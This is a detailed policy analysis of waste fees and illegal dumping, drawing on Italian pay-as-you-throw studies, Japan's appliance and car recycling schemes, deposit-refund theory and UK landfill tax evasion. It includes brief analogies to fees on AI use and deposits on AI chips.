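Colussi, Romagnoli and Villar (2022), in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Taxing Waste*, studied 333 municipalities that adopted it between 2010 and 2019, comparing early adopters with those that had yet to start. They report that unsorted waste fell by 43% and total waste by 9%, with no significant change in sorted waste. The 43% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 35%.

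Valente (2020), in *Policy evaluation of waste pricing programs using heterogeneous causal effect estimation*, compared 194 municipalities that charged the fee with about 3,400 that did not, all in northern and central Italy. A machine-learning method matched towns on 90 characteristics, including income, politics and past waste. By the third year, the fee had cut unsorted waste by 50%, or 110 kilograms per person. Recycling had risen by 80 kilograms per person, and total waste had fallen by 25 kilograms. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of the reduction in unsorted waste came from households recycling more.

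The most recent evaluation, *Environmental and economic effects of pay-as-you-throw waste taxation* (2026), covers the Emilia-Romagna region and compares three statistical methods for fees introduced in different years. The sorted share of waste rose by 10 percentage points, almost entirely because unsorted waste fell. The quantity of sorted waste did not grow significantly. The study interprets this as waste prevention. Its abstract mentions no measure of dumping.

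Both national studies looked for waste tourism, and neither found a significant effect. Colussi and colleagues checked total waste and street waste in towns bordering those that adopted the fee. Valente took towns without a fee and compared those that bordered a charging town with those farther away.

### Prevention or leakage

A town's recycling rate can rise without anyone recycling more. Suppose each resident puts out 300 kilograms of sorted waste and 200 of unsorted waste a year, so 60% of it is sorted. If a fee cuts the unsorted waste to 129 kilograms and the sorted waste stays the same, the sorted share rises to 70%.

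The missing 71 kilograms may be waste that people avoided creating, for example by using less packaging and wasting less food, or waste that they burned, dumped or put in other people's bins. Collection statistics don't distinguish these from home composting.

In Valente's results, sorting leaves 25 to 30 of the 110 kilograms unexplained. Applying Colussi and colleagues' percentages to the average amounts that charging towns collected in 2010 gives a fall of about 67 kilograms per person in unsorted waste but only 40 in total waste, so sorted waste would have to rise by 27. This estimate is rough, because averages of percentage changes need not add up, but it suggests that sorting may explain more of the fall than their headline result implies, since that result seems to leave almost all of it unexplained.

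Italian statistics still count some dumped rubbish. They include unsorted street waste in the unsorted total, so a bag left on the pavement counts once the town's cleaners pick it up. The total misses rubbish only if residents burn it or leave it where the cleaners don't go, such as in a ravine or a bin outside the town. Colussi and colleagues found, if anything, less recyclable street waste after the fee began. But their street-waste data start only in 2016 and exclude the mixed rubbish that a fee gives people a reason to dump.

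Timing also helps distinguish dumping from prevention, because people can start dumping bags on the first day of a fee but need time to form habits that produce less waste. Valente found no significant fall in total waste in the first year, a fall in some municipalities in the second, and a fall in all of them by the third, which suggests prevention. However, Colussi and colleagues found an 8% drop in the year of adoption, which could be early dumping or a response to the information campaigns that usually accompany a new fee.

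If people dump waste to save money, dumping should also increase with the price of a bag, and total collected waste should keep falling. In Valente's data, fees above 9 cents a litre moved more waste into recycling but did not reduce total waste any further. This fits better with people producing less waste than with dumping, although some of the extra recycling may have been ordinary rubbish put in the wrong bin.

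Colussi and colleagues also tested for dumping indirectly, using evasion of the Italian television licence fee to measure how readily residents dodge charges. Unsorted waste fell almost twice as much in the most compliant towns as in the least compliant. If dumping had caused most of the fall, one would expect a larger fall in the least compliant towns. But people who dodge charges may also leave their waste bill unpaid, in which case the fee gives them no reason to change how they dispose of waste.

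Councils could get more direct evidence by weighing what their crews clear from roadsides and woods before and after a fee begins, and comparing it with the same figures from towns without a fee. They could also sort samples from recycling bins to find misplaced rubbish. Records of household purchases would show whether people bought less packaging, but Colussi and colleagues note that Italy has no consumption data for municipalities or provinces.

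The places studied may also have had less illegal dumping than elsewhere. Valente left out southern Italy, partly because illegal disposal distorts the waste figures there and partly because no southern town in the data had adopted the fee. The Italian results therefore come from regions with more reliable records and probably fewer people who dump.

### Why dumping might differ between places

Price is the obvious candidate, but Charlottesville had the lowest fee of the five places.

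| Place | Typical fee per litre of rubbish |
|---|---|
| Charlottesville, 1992 | 0.7 US cents |
| South Korea, 2001 | 1.7 US cents |
| Dutch bag schemes, 1997–2006 | 1.7 euro cents |
| Vaud, 2013 | 5.7 Swiss centimes |
| Northern and central Italy, 2012–2015 | 8 euro cents (range 1 to 18) |

These figures ignore inflation and differences in income, and the Dutch figure is converted from a price per kilogram, but the gap between Charlottesville and Vaud or Italy is too wide for adjustments to reverse. A higher price may still increase dumping within one country, as Kim and colleagues found, but price cannot explain why researchers found so little sign of dumping in Europe.

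All five places, including Charlottesville, offered free recycling, so its availability does not explain the difference. The types of waste it covered may matter more. Dutch law requires municipalities to collect food and garden waste separately, and those with bag fees often did so for free. Korean households at first had to put food waste in the paid bags. By 2001, 57% of them were separating it, and recorded violations had fallen well below their early peak. The two trends may be unrelated, but households that can dispose of most of their waste for free have less left that they could dump to avoid the fee.

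South Korea's maximum fine in 1995 was high enough that a 1 in 300 chance of being caught would have cancelled the saving from dumping a 20-litre bag, even with officials fining only one recorded offender in fifteen. Yet more than a million recorded violations suggest that many people didn't know the rules, didn't expect to be caught or didn't expect a fine. Italian towns rely more on making dumping harder to do and easier to detect. Valente mentions locked bins, drones, camera traps, and charging every household in a building when somebody there breaks the rules, so that neighbours watch each other.

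Social norms may keep people from dumping even when no inspector would catch them. Dijkgraaf and Gradus suggest that Oostzaan had little dumping partly because residents of a small municipality watch one another. Norms can also change after a fee begins. In Vaud, fewer residents called the fee unfair after living with it, and the highest price they would vote for rose from 0.89 to 1.55 francs a bag. People who accept a fee are probably less likely to evade it, but Carattini and colleagues did not test this.

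Population density could discourage dumping or encourage it. The Korea Environmental Policy Bulletin argues that dumping is not much of a problem in big cities, because neighbours would notice and nobody would risk a fine to save about 300 won. Allers and Hoeben report that people in the Netherlands often believe the opposite, that densely populated municipalities have too little social cohesion to prevent dumping. Such municipalities seldom adopt the fee, so the Dutch evidence comes mainly from places where neighbours are more likely to know each other.

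More people may see someone dumping rubbish on a crowded street, but they may be strangers who don't care. Korean cities also had some dumping on vacant lots after the fee began. In response, a 1999 law let local governments order landowners to clear the rubbish and fine those who didn't do so within a month, which gave owners a reason to watch their lots.

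## Japan's appliance fee: paying at disposal or at purchase

Since 2001, Japan has charged households to discard large appliances, and its municipalities have recorded the abandoned ones they find, which are easier to count than dumped bags of rubbish. Japan also charges for recycling cars, but owners normally pay that fee when they buy the car. Comparing the two schemes gives some idea of how much the timing of payment affects dumping.

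### The fee from April 2001

The Home Appliance Recycling Law made manufacturers responsible for recycling televisions, refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners, and made households pay when they discarded one. Matsumoto and Takeuchi, in *The effect of unit pricing on illegal dumping*, list the standard charges: 2,400 yen (about $20) for a washing machine, 2,700 for a television, 3,500 for an air conditioner and 4,600 (about $38) for a refrigerator. Households also paid a shop to take the appliance to a collection depot. Before the law, most municipalities that charged for collecting such items charged less than 1,500 yen, so the cost of legal disposal more than doubled.

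The government expected some dumping and had raised the maximum penalty in October 2000. An individual who dumped an appliance risked up to five years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, about 2,200 times the fee for a refrigerator.

European law, by contrast, lets consumers return old appliances for free. Matsumoto and Takeuchi see two advantages in charging at disposal. Japanese households already owned a huge number of appliances whose recycling nobody had paid for in advance, and appliances last so long that the cost of recycling them can change between purchase and disposal.

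The Japan Times' *Appliance dumping rises 25 month after new law* (2001) reports that appliance dumping in 86 surveyed municipalities was 25% higher in April 2001 than a year earlier. Officials warned that the sample was small and that many consumers had rushed to discard appliances in March, before the fee began. That rush was a legal way to avoid the fee, and it left fewer old appliances to discard in April, so the rise might otherwise have been larger.

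### Dumping and the distance to a depot

Most manufacturers charged the same fees everywhere, so Matsumoto and Takeuchi could not compare places with high and low fees. They looked at transport costs instead, but had no data on what shops charged, so they used route-planning software to measure the road distance from each municipality to the nearest depot. Manufacturers had formed two groups with 190 depots each, and the average distance was about 25 kilometres.

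Their sample covered 2,978 of Japan's 3,213 municipalities. They related the number of appliances found dumped per 1,000 residents in 2003 to the distance, adjusting for income, unemployment, population density, the number of appliances owned and the share of crimes police solved.

An extra 10 kilometres to the depot was associated with 0.07 to 0.10 more dumped appliances per 1,000 residents, or 5% to 7% of the average of 1.4. The effect was clear for refrigerators and washing machines, weaker for televisions and not significant for air conditioners. Few people would take an air conditioner off the wall to dump it, and the shop that installs a new one usually takes the old one away.

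This is evidence that dumping rises with the cost of legal disposal, but it doesn't show how much dumping the fee itself caused. Without transport prices, nobody can convert the effect of an extra kilometre into the effect of an extra yen. Remote places may also have more secluded spots for dumping, which the adjustment for population density may not fully capture.

Another result supports the cost explanation. Shops could refuse some appliances, such as those whose manufacturer had gone out of business, and some municipalities collected these as a public service. Those municipalities had about 0.16 fewer dumped appliances per 1,000 residents.

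Dumping differed more with policing than with distance. Where the share of crimes the police solved was 10 percentage points higher, municipalities found about 0.5 fewer dumped appliances per 1,000 residents, as large a difference as the one associated with 50 to 70 kilometres of distance. However, the police figures cover whole prefectures, and prefectures where the police solve more crimes may differ in other ways.

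### Reports from postal workers and taxi drivers

To find out which local measures had slowed the growth of dumping, Matsumoto and Takeuchi then tested whether dumping rose less where a measure was already in place in 2001. Across 2,911 municipalities, it rose by an average of 0.53 appliances per 1,000 residents between 2001 and 2003.

| Measure | Municipalities using it in 2001 | Estimated effect on the rise, per 1,000 residents |
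|---|---|---|
| Reports from post offices or taxi companies | 23% | −0.26 |
| Reporting system with the police | 14% | −0.14 |
| Reports from residents | 28% | −0.08 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1.5% | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Posters, leaflets and signs | 39% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Patrols | 54% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Subsidies for the recycling fee | 0.7% | +0.19 (not significant) |

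Postal workers and taxi drivers travel the same roads every day, so they can report an abandoned television before people dump more beside it. Matsumoto and Takeuchi think early discovery matters because people tend to dump where others already have.

The estimate for the police is doubtful, because the paper marks it as highly significant but reports a standard error as large as the estimate. The results for cameras and subsidies are weak evidence either way, since only about 44 municipalities had cameras and about 20 paid subsidies. The lack of a clear effect from patrols is more informative, because more than half the municipalities ran them.

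Better reporting may also explain part of the apparent success of the reporting systems. The share of municipalities working with post offices or taxi companies rose from 23% to 40% between 2001 and 2003. The study counts those that started during this period among the municipalities without such arrangements, but they would have begun to find appliances they had previously missed. Their recorded dumping would have risen faster even if actual dumping had not, making the early adopters look more successful than they were.

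### Dumping fell while the fee stayed

The Association for Electric Home Appliances' *家電リサイクル 年次報告書 2025年（令和7年）度版*, an annual report on the scheme, gives national estimates from the Environment Ministry's surveys. Municipalities found about 122,200 dumped appliances in the fiscal year 2000 (April 2000 to March 2001), 138,500 in the first year of the fee and 176,400 in 2003, a rise of 44% in three years. The 2000 figure is weak because it comes from municipalities with only 21% of the population, while later surveys covered more than 90%.

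Dumping then declined, apart from a second peak of 161,400 appliances in 2011. By 2024 it was down to 28,500, 84% below the 2003 level. Yet households still pay at disposal, according to *家電リサイクル法に基づくリサイクルの実施状況等について* (2026), an outline of the scheme by Japan's environment and industry ministries.

The peak in 2011 followed a surge in discarded televisions, which meant there were more available to dump. The number of tube televisions that reached the depots rose from 5.4 million in 2008 to 17.4 million in 2010, according to the Association for Electric Home Appliances' *家電リサイクル 年次報告書 2024年（令和6年）度版*.

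Even at its worst, recorded dumping was small compared with legal disposal. In 2003 municipalities found one dumped appliance for every 59 that reached the depots. In 2024 the ratio was about one to 510. The total of 14.58 million appliances that reached the depots in 2024 comes from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *家電リサイクル法の施行状況（引取実績）及び家電メーカー各社による家電リサイクル実績をまとめました（令和6年度分）* (2026), and the number of dumped appliances of each kind comes from the Ministry of the Environment's *令和６年度廃家電の不法投棄等の状況について* (2026).

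| Fiscal year 2024 | Reached the depots | Found dumped | Dumped per 10,000 that reached the depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube televisions | 461,000 | 6,664 | 145 |
| Flat-screen televisions | 3,154,000 | 10,924 | 35 |
| Refrigerators and freezers | 3,230,000 | 6,261 | 19 |
| Washing machines and dryers | 3,780,000 | 3,846 | 10 |
| Air conditioners | 3,961,000 | 516 | 1.3 |

The size of the fee does not explain this order. In 2001 air conditioners had the second-highest fee, but people hardly ever dump them. Televisions are easier to carry and don't need an installer to remove them.

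About a third of the appliances that municipalities recovered in 2024 had been left at ordinary rubbish collection points, and only 7% in forests and forest parks. As in Charlottesville, convenience seems to matter, since someone who leaves a television beside the household rubbish avoids the fee without driving anywhere.

More than nine in ten municipalities now take some measure against dumping, which may have contributed to the decline. Some appliances may also have gone to scrap yards instead of being dumped. A survey of waste companies by Japan's Ministry of the Environment and METI, *廃棄物処分業者における特定家庭用機器廃棄物の適正処理の状況について* (2026), leaves out yards that handle old appliances as something other than waste. A household that gives a washing machine to such a yard can avoid the fee without adding to the dumping figures. Off-the-books disposal may therefore have declined less than dumping did.

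### Cars: paying in advance

Under Japan's car recycling law, in full force since January 2005, the buyer of a new car pays a recycling deposit into a national fund. The deposit covers the later treatment of refrigerant gas, airbags and shredder residue, the plastic, rubber and other material left after a shredder separates out the metal. The average deposit was 11,164 yen in fiscal year 2024, according to *自動車リサイクル制度の施行状況の評価・検討に関する報告書（案）*, a 2026 draft review of the scheme by Japan's Industrial Structure Council and Central Environment Council.

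The fund pays the manufacturers when they take these materials back for recycling. The last owner gets no refund for scrapping the car but owes no further recycling fee. An owner who exports the car can reclaim the deposit with interest.

*自動車リサイクル法の施行状況* (METI and Ministry of the Environment, 2025) reports that the number of dumped or improperly stored cars in Japan fell 98%, from 218,359 in September 2004 to 4,666 in March 2025. These figures count the cars present on each date, not the cars abandoned each year. About nine in ten of the cars counted in 2004 were improperly stored. The number dumped fell from 22,499 to 752.

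The Japanese Environment Ministry's *自動車リサイクルの現状* attributes the fall in abandoned cars to payment at purchase. That explanation is doubtful for the early years, because owners of cars already on the road paid at their next compulsory inspection, or at scrapping if that came first. In fiscal year 2005, owners scrapped 3.05 million cars and the fund received 2.58 million payments at scrapping, so most of these owners paid at disposal, as they would for a refrigerator. Yet the number of abandoned and improperly stored cars fell by about 60% that year.

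Scrap prices are one alternative explanation. Steel scrap sold for about 6,200 yen a tonne in June 2001, 20,600 in January 2005 and 68,100 in July 2008. When scrap was cheap and landfill for shredder residue was expensive, the owner of an old car could have to pay somebody to take it. Higher scrap prices gave dismantlers a reason to pay for such cars and to clear those already in yards.

The law also raised the value of old cars by making manufacturers take the shredder residue. That would have helped reduce dumping whether owners paid for its treatment at purchase or at disposal.

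Counts of newly found abandoned vehicles are better evidence on prepayment than the national total, which also depends on how fast people clear cars abandoned earlier. Osaka Prefecture's *令和6年度における放置自動車に関する実態調査結果について* reports how many abandoned vehicles officials found each year. The count seems to include motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to cars.

| Fiscal year | Dumped or improperly stored cars in Japan at year's end | Abandoned vehicles found in Osaka during the year |
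|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 140,436 | 4,993 |
| 2005 | 57,000 | 4,839 |
| 2006 | 35,000 | 4,309 |
| 2007 | 23,000 | 2,293 |
| 2008 | 15,000 | 1,227 |
| 2009 | 11,000 | 1,185 |
| 2024 | 4,666 | 100 |

In Osaka the number fell by only 14% in the two years after 2004, then almost halved in 2007 and again in 2008. By fiscal year 2007, owners had paid deposits on more than 90% of Japan's cars. Osaka's pattern fits an effect of prepayment better than the national total does, but scrap prices were also high in those years.

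The financial crisis temporarily separated the effects of scrap prices and prepayment. By November 2008, scrap had fallen to 13,000 yen a tonne, well below its price when the law began, but most owners had already paid the fee. If high scrap prices alone had been preventing abandonment, it should have returned on a large scale. New cases across Japan rose from 1,259 in fiscal 2007 to 2,043 in fiscal 2008, but remote islands accounted for most of the increase, and the number fell again the next year. Abandonment remained very rare compared with the 3.58 million cars that owners scrapped in 2008.

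Prepayment thus probably helped keep abandonment low, although it can't explain most of the initial fall. Cars are also easier to trace than appliances, because Japan's registration and recycling records cover most cars from first inspection until export or scrapping, while no comparable records link a refrigerator to its owner.

### Why charge at purchase?

The theory behind such schemes comes from a model Fullerton and Kinnaman published in 1995. In its simplest version, households can only put out their rubbish or recycle it. The best collection fee then equals the cost of handling the rubbish, such as trucks, labour and landfill, plus the environmental harm.

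If households can also dump, the government would ideally charge them for the harm that dumping does. It can't bill people it doesn't see, but it can get the same result indirectly, because a household must eventually dispose of everything it buys. If the government adds a sum to the price of every item and takes the same sum off the charge for each method of disposal, the household's total bill for each method stays the same.

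Let *C* be the resource cost of proper disposal, *E* its environmental harm and *H* the harm from dumping. The ideal charges are *C* + *E* for proper disposal, *H* for dumping and nothing at purchase. Adding *H* at purchase and subtracting it from both disposal charges gives:

charge at purchase = *H*

charge for proper disposal = *C* + *E* − *H*

charge for dumping = *H* − *H* = 0

The government no longer needs to charge people for dumping, because everyone has paid that charge in advance and those who dispose of the item properly get it back. If dumping does more harm than proper disposal costs, *C* + *E* − *H* is negative and the government should pay people to hand the item in. The same reasoning applies to recycling, with its own costs in place of *C* and *E*.

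Suppose that recycling a refrigerator costs 4,000 yen and does 600 yen of environmental harm, while dumping it does 10,000 yen of harm. Taking the refrigerator to the depot costs the household 2,000 yen, and dumping it costs the household 1,000 yen in petrol and effort.

| Yen | Charge at purchase | Charge at the depot | Household's total cost if it recycles | Household's total cost if it dumps |
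|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: 10,000 yen charge for dumping | 0 | 4,600 | 6,600 | 11,000 |
| Fee at disposal | 0 | 4,600 | 6,600 | 1,000 |
| Prepaid fee | 4,600 | 0 | 6,600 | 5,600 |
| Deposit and refund | 10,000 | −5,400 | 6,600 | 11,000 |

With a fee at disposal, the household saves 5,600 yen by dumping. Prepayment cuts the saving to 1,000 yen, which may still tempt a household far from a depot. The deposit and refund make dumping 4,400 yen more expensive than recycling, as the ideal charge would. The government keeps 4,600 yen of the deposit, enough to cover the cost of recycling and the harm recycling does.

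Japan's car scheme resembles the prepaid fee in the table, because an owner who scraps a car gets nothing back. Such a fee works well if proper disposal is easy. Where it isn't, the government can pay a refund or lower the cost of transport. Japan's car fund lowers transport costs for remote islands, and in fiscal year 2024 it helped ship 20,024 old cars from them.

A refund doesn't have to exceed the disposal fee. If dumping did only 3,000 yen of harm, the government would charge 3,000 yen at purchase and another 1,600 at the depot.

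A tax on goods normally makes work less rewarding and untaxed leisure more attractive. Fullerton and Kinnaman argue that the tax can still be part of the best policy, because consumption, unlike leisure, creates waste to dispose of.

The same approach can work for other activities that the government can't observe. Fullerton and Wolverton, in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, propose combining a presumptive tax with an environmental subsidy. The tax charges everyone as if they had caused harm, and the subsidy rewards those who avoid causing it. The two can apply to different transactions, provided the government can observe both. For example, a government could tax motor oil when a garage buys it and pay the garage for the used oil it returns. The government would not need to catch anyone pouring oil down a drain. A deposit on AI chips might similarly reduce the need to find hidden ones.

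### Fraud, running costs and money tied up

A refund replaces the incentive to hide disposal with an incentive to fake it. In the example, anyone who brought in a refrigerator on which nobody had paid a deposit would gain 5,400 yen, less the cost of transport. People might import old refrigerators to claim the refund, or present the same one twice. Even if nobody cheated, the government would owe refunds on refrigerators bought before the scheme began, although it had never received deposits on them.

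Cars avoid much of this because each has its own record and, unlike household appliances, must undergo compulsory inspections. These let the government collect from existing owners, who paid on 31 million cars at inspection in fiscal year 2005 alone.

Even so, some reports in the car scheme may be false. Dismantlers must recover airbags, but they can report that a car arrived without them, for instance after an accident. Such reports are at least about twice as common for cars that leave Japan as stripped shells. Japan's Industrial Structure Council and Central Environment Council suspect that some dismantlers leave the airbags in place for buyers abroad to use and report them missing. A check on the 30 businesses with the highest rates of such reports found hardly any violations, but the cars may have gone before inspectors arrived. Many local authorities also said they did not check whether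 dismantlers had recovered the airbags.

Keeping these records costs money. Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists about 2.4 billion yen in running costs for the car scheme in fiscal year 2024, and another 3.8 billion for rebuilding its computer system. The fund paid manufacturers 28.3 billion yen for recycling that year, so running costs added roughly 9% to that amount. A deposit on cheap goods could easily cost more to run than it saved by reducing dumping.

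Deposits also tie up buyers' money. At the end of March 2025, the car fund held 863 billion yen for 81.5 million vehicles. The average car lasts 17 years. Over that time, an owner who could have earned 2% a year on an 11,164-yen deposit would give up about 4,500 yen in interest. The real loss is smaller because the fund invests the money, mostly in government bonds, and the interest helps pay for recycling.

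Car manufacturers must also set the deposit long before they know what recycling will cost, which was one reason Japan chose to charge for appliances at disposal. As a group, they lost money on recycling at first, but since fiscal year 2009 they have received more than they spent. Under a change planned for fiscal year 2026, they will claim only their actual costs.

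## The UK landfill tax: a per-tonne charge on firms

Firms would pay most of a fee on AI, and a firm that finds a way to cheat can use it thousands of times. The UK landfill tax has charged firms a per-unit fee for 30 years. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, estimates that a third of the tax due goes unpaid.

### Two rates for a tonne of waste

Landfill operators owe the tax on every tonne of waste they bury, and they pass the cost on to the firms and councils that bring it. Most waste is taxed at the standard rate, but a much lower rate applies to soil, rocks and other inert material, which pollutes less. HMRC's *Environmental Taxes Bulletin historical rates* lists the original rates, and HMRC's *Landfill Tax rates* (2025) lists the recent ones. The recent rates apply in England and Northern Ireland, since Scotland and Wales now have their own versions of the tax.

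| £ per tonne from | Standard rate | Lower rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| April 2024 | 103.70 | 3.30 | 100.40 |
| April 2025 | 126.15 | 4.05 | 122.10 |
| April 2026 | 130.75 | 8.65 | 122.10 |

The tax brought in £486 million in 2024–25, according to HMRC's *Environmental Taxes Bulletin commentary (March 2026)* (2026).

### Misdescribed, unlicensed or abandoned

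Landfill sites weigh incoming lorries, which makes tonnage hard to hide. But the weight doesn't show what is in the load, so firms can cheat by describing mixed waste as inert to get the lower tax rate. A haulier may deceive the site operator to pay less at the gate, or the operator may charge customers the standard rate, declare the waste at the lower rate and keep the difference.

The UK government regards a material called "qualifying fines" as a significant source of the missing tax. These are the small particles left when firms sort and sieve mixed waste, and they qualify for the lower rate if they are mostly inert. An inspector can't easily tell by eye whether a heap qualifies. A fee on AI that charged less for some uses, such as research, would give firms a similar reason to relabel their work.

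Other operators bury or pile up waste at sites without permits, and pay nothing. Waste left at such sites has been subject to landfill tax since 2018, and HMRC's *Landfill Tax* states that the standard rate applies to all of it, even clean soil.

Contractors can also take a customer's money for disposal and abandon the waste in a field or wood. Steve Molyneux of the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, told a parliamentary inquiry that "the money goes with the waste." The customer only wants to get rid of the waste and may never learn where it went. The comparison with AI is weak here, because a customer who buys tokens notices if they don't arrive. A reseller could still collect the fee from customers and keep it, but the reseller's supplier would have its own count of the tokens.

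Take an articulated lorry carrying 20 tonnes of mixed builders' waste at the current rates:

| What happens to the load | Tax paid | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Landfilled and declared correctly | £2,615 | – |
| Landfilled and declared as inert | £173 | £2,442 |
| Left at an unlicensed site | Nothing | £2,615 |

A firm that misdescribed one such load every working day would save about £610,000 a year. Leaving the waste at an unlicensed site also avoids the landfill's own charge. The example is consistent with evidence in the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee's *Serious and organised waste crime* (2025), where a manager at the waste company Veolia put the saving from illegally disposing of one lorry-load at £2,500.

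### How much tax is missing

Each year, HMRC estimates the "tax gap", the difference between the tax that firms and people should pay and what they do pay. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the landfill tax gap at £240 million in 2024–25, or 33.2% of the tax due. Its summary chapter puts the gap for all UK taxes together at 6.4%.

HMRC calls the landfill figure "illustrative", meaning that it has no direct measurement and relies on simple models and assumptions. It combines tax receipts, the results of its own compliance work and Environment Agency data on unauthorised sites. For 2024–25, HMRC estimated that firms had initially failed to pay £330 million in tax. Subtracting the £80 million or so recovered through compliance work left £240 million after rounding. Adding the £490 million that firms owed on the books brought the total due to £730 million.

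At that year's standard rate, £240 million is the tax on about 2.3 million tonnes. For comparison, *EA's latest priority list shows 2.11m tonnes of potentially 'rogue' waste* (2026) reports 2.11 million tonnes at the Environment Agency's "high priority" sites in mid-2026, although that waste may have built up over several years.

HMRC rates the uncertainty of its tax gap estimate as "high", and its revisions support that rating. In October 2025 a Treasury minister quoted a gap of 22.6%, or about £150 million, for 2023–24, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Landfill Tax* (2025). By June 2026 HMRC had raised the figure for the same year to 34.8%, or £260 million, after the Environment Agency identified more non-compliance at unauthorised sites and HMRC began averaging its compliance results over six years instead of three. The estimate can therefore rise because inspectors look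 harder, even if firms evade no more tax.

The long-term trend is also misleading. The gap was only 3.3% in 2005–06, but it excluded waste dumped at unauthorised sites, which was not yet subject to the tax.

Other official figures are hard to reconcile with HMRC's. The Lords committee cites an estimate that 38 million tonnes of waste a year, about a fifth of the total, are handled illegally at some point. Taxing all of it at the standard rate would have raised about £3.9 billion, 16 times HMRC's estimate of the missing tax. The true loss must be far lower, because much of that waste would never have gone to landfill, but nobody knows how much lower.

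An HMRC official also told the committee that civil action against misdescription had yielded about £316 million in 2024–25. That would cancel nearly all of the £330 million firms failed to pay, so the figure probably has a broader scope than the £80 million in the tax gap calculation.

### Many warning letters, few prosecutions

The Environment Agency stopped illegal activity at 1,691 waste sites in the three years to March 2024, taking an average of about five months per site. It brought 194 successful prosecutions in the same period. The pace has since increased. The *Waste Crime Action Plan* (2026) from Defra, the environment ministry, reports 1,205 sites stopped in the 18 months to the end of 2025 and 122 prosecutions, ten of which led to immediate prison sentences.

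Most cases end with a letter or nothing at all. The Lords committee published the outcomes for the three years to March 2025:

| Outcome | Illegal waste offences | Breaches of a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice letter | 892 | 145 |
| Warning letter | 598 | 87 |
| No further action | 483 | 103 |
| Prosecution | 94 | 62 |
| Other | 154 | 52 |
| Total | 2,221 | 449 |

Prosecution followed in 14% of the permit cases but only 4% of the others. Breaches by permit holders may be easier to prove, because the agency knows who they are and what they agreed to. But the difference also supports the industry's complaint that licensed firms get more scrutiny than criminals do. Anna Willetts, a solicitor who defends waste companies, described eight officers visiting a licensed site because they thought some wood was in the wrong place. When her client pointed out that someone down the road was burning tyres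 without a permit, the agency replied that it did not regulate that person.

Treasury rules partly explain this, because they reserve permit fees for supervising permit holders. The agency's core budget for fighting waste crime has been £10 million a year since 2018. A firm that registers therefore pays for its own inspection, while one that doesn't register avoids the fee and attracts less attention.

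HMRC has never secured a criminal conviction for landfill tax fraud. It uses civil powers to recover the money instead, and the Lords committee concluded that the offence had been "effectively decriminalised".

Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences for waste offences, but they often impose lighter penalties. *Waste operator sentenced after making £71k from airfield dumping* (2026) reports on a man who ran an illegal site at a former wartime airfield in Suffolk. He received a suspended sentence and a £10,000 fine, about a seventh of the £71,000 he had made.

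Illegal dumping does more damage when regulators are slow to stop it. In Hoad's Wood, a protected woodland in Kent, criminals cleared several acres of trees in 2020 and dumped more than 30,000 tonnes of waste over the next three years. People reported the clearance at the time, but the Environment Agency did not obtain an order restricting access until January 2024. At roughly £100 a tonne, the landfill tax on that waste would have been about £3 million, while clearing it was expected to cost up to £15 million.

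### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Lords committee took evidence in September and October 2025 and asked for an independent review of how the authorities deal with waste crime. The committee's chair, Baroness Sheehan, wrote again in December to express "deep disappointment" at the government's reply (Circular Online, *Lords write to environment secretary over “complacent” response to waste crime inquiry*). In a Lords debate in February 2026, she called the inquiry's findings "profoundly disturbing" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Agency*, 2026).

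The Treasury had proposed to raise the lower rate every year until it met the standard rate in 2030. With a single rate, nobody would save tax by describing mixed waste as soil. But the tax on 20 tonnes of real soil would rise from £173 to £2,615 at today's standard rate, so builders would have far more reason to dump it illegally.

Waste companies feared this too. Sam Corp of the Environmental Services Association, which represents them, told the Lords that a single rate would greatly reduce misdescription but might increase illegal dumping. The manager from Veolia warned that a single rate could close many of the remaining landfills and send waste to poorly regulated quarry restoration projects, where no tax is due. Dan Cooke of the Chartered Institution of Wastes Management raised the problem of abandoned landfills. Operators must set aside money to clean up their sites, but those who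 claim to take only inert waste set aside too little if they have buried more harmful waste.

These companies have a commercial interest in the tax, but their argument about soil follows from the hiding condition set out earlier. Mondaq's *Landfill tax reform* reports that other respondents to the consultation also warned that steep increases could encourage illegal dumping.

The government dropped its plan for a single rate in November 2025. HMRC's *Landfill Tax* (2025) explains that the government will instead raise the lower rate each year by the same number of pounds as the standard rate, to keep the gap from growing. The tax saved by misdescribing a tonne of standard-rate waste as lower-rate therefore stayed at £122.10 in 2026. Resource Media's *Tax retreat* reports that the increase in the lower rate should raise an extra £35 million in 2026–27, and that waste used to fill old quarries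 remains exempt.

The government also kept the special treatment of qualifying fines. Disputes over how to classify waste will therefore continue, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Landfill Tax*. Ministers announced further changes to the tax in the October 2026 Budget, the trade news site Letsrecycle reports in *Autumn Budget* (2026).

Most of the other reforms concern licensing and enforcement. Firms that carry or trade waste have only had to complete a light registration without background checks, and one person registered a dead dog. Under the Waste Crime Action Plan, these firms will need permits, and offenders will face up to five years in prison. Since October 2026, sites that receive waste have had to record it in a national digital system, which will later cover other operators. This should make it easier to spot waste that leaves one firm and never reaches another.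 HMRC also plans to make some permit renewals depend on the applicant's tax record.

The plan gives the Environment Agency another £45 million over three years. *EA launched 30 criminal investigations under Operation Unite* (2026) reports that the agency also suspended 17 permits during the 18-week campaign. The agency made 36 arrests between April and November, according to Defra's *We must keep up the pressure* (2026).

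Defra's *PM orders crackdown on the criminal gangs profiting from illegal waste* (2026) announced that the maximum fine for dumping or mistreating waste would rise from £300 to £5,000. Serious offenders already risked prosecution, but for anyone who faced only this fine, the old maximum was about a ninth of the tax saved on one 20-tonne load. The new maximum may still be too low, because the Environment Agency believes that only about 27% of waste crime is reported. Even if every reported load led to the full £5,000 fine, the average fine across all illegal loads would be £1,350, about half the tax saved on a 20-tonne load.

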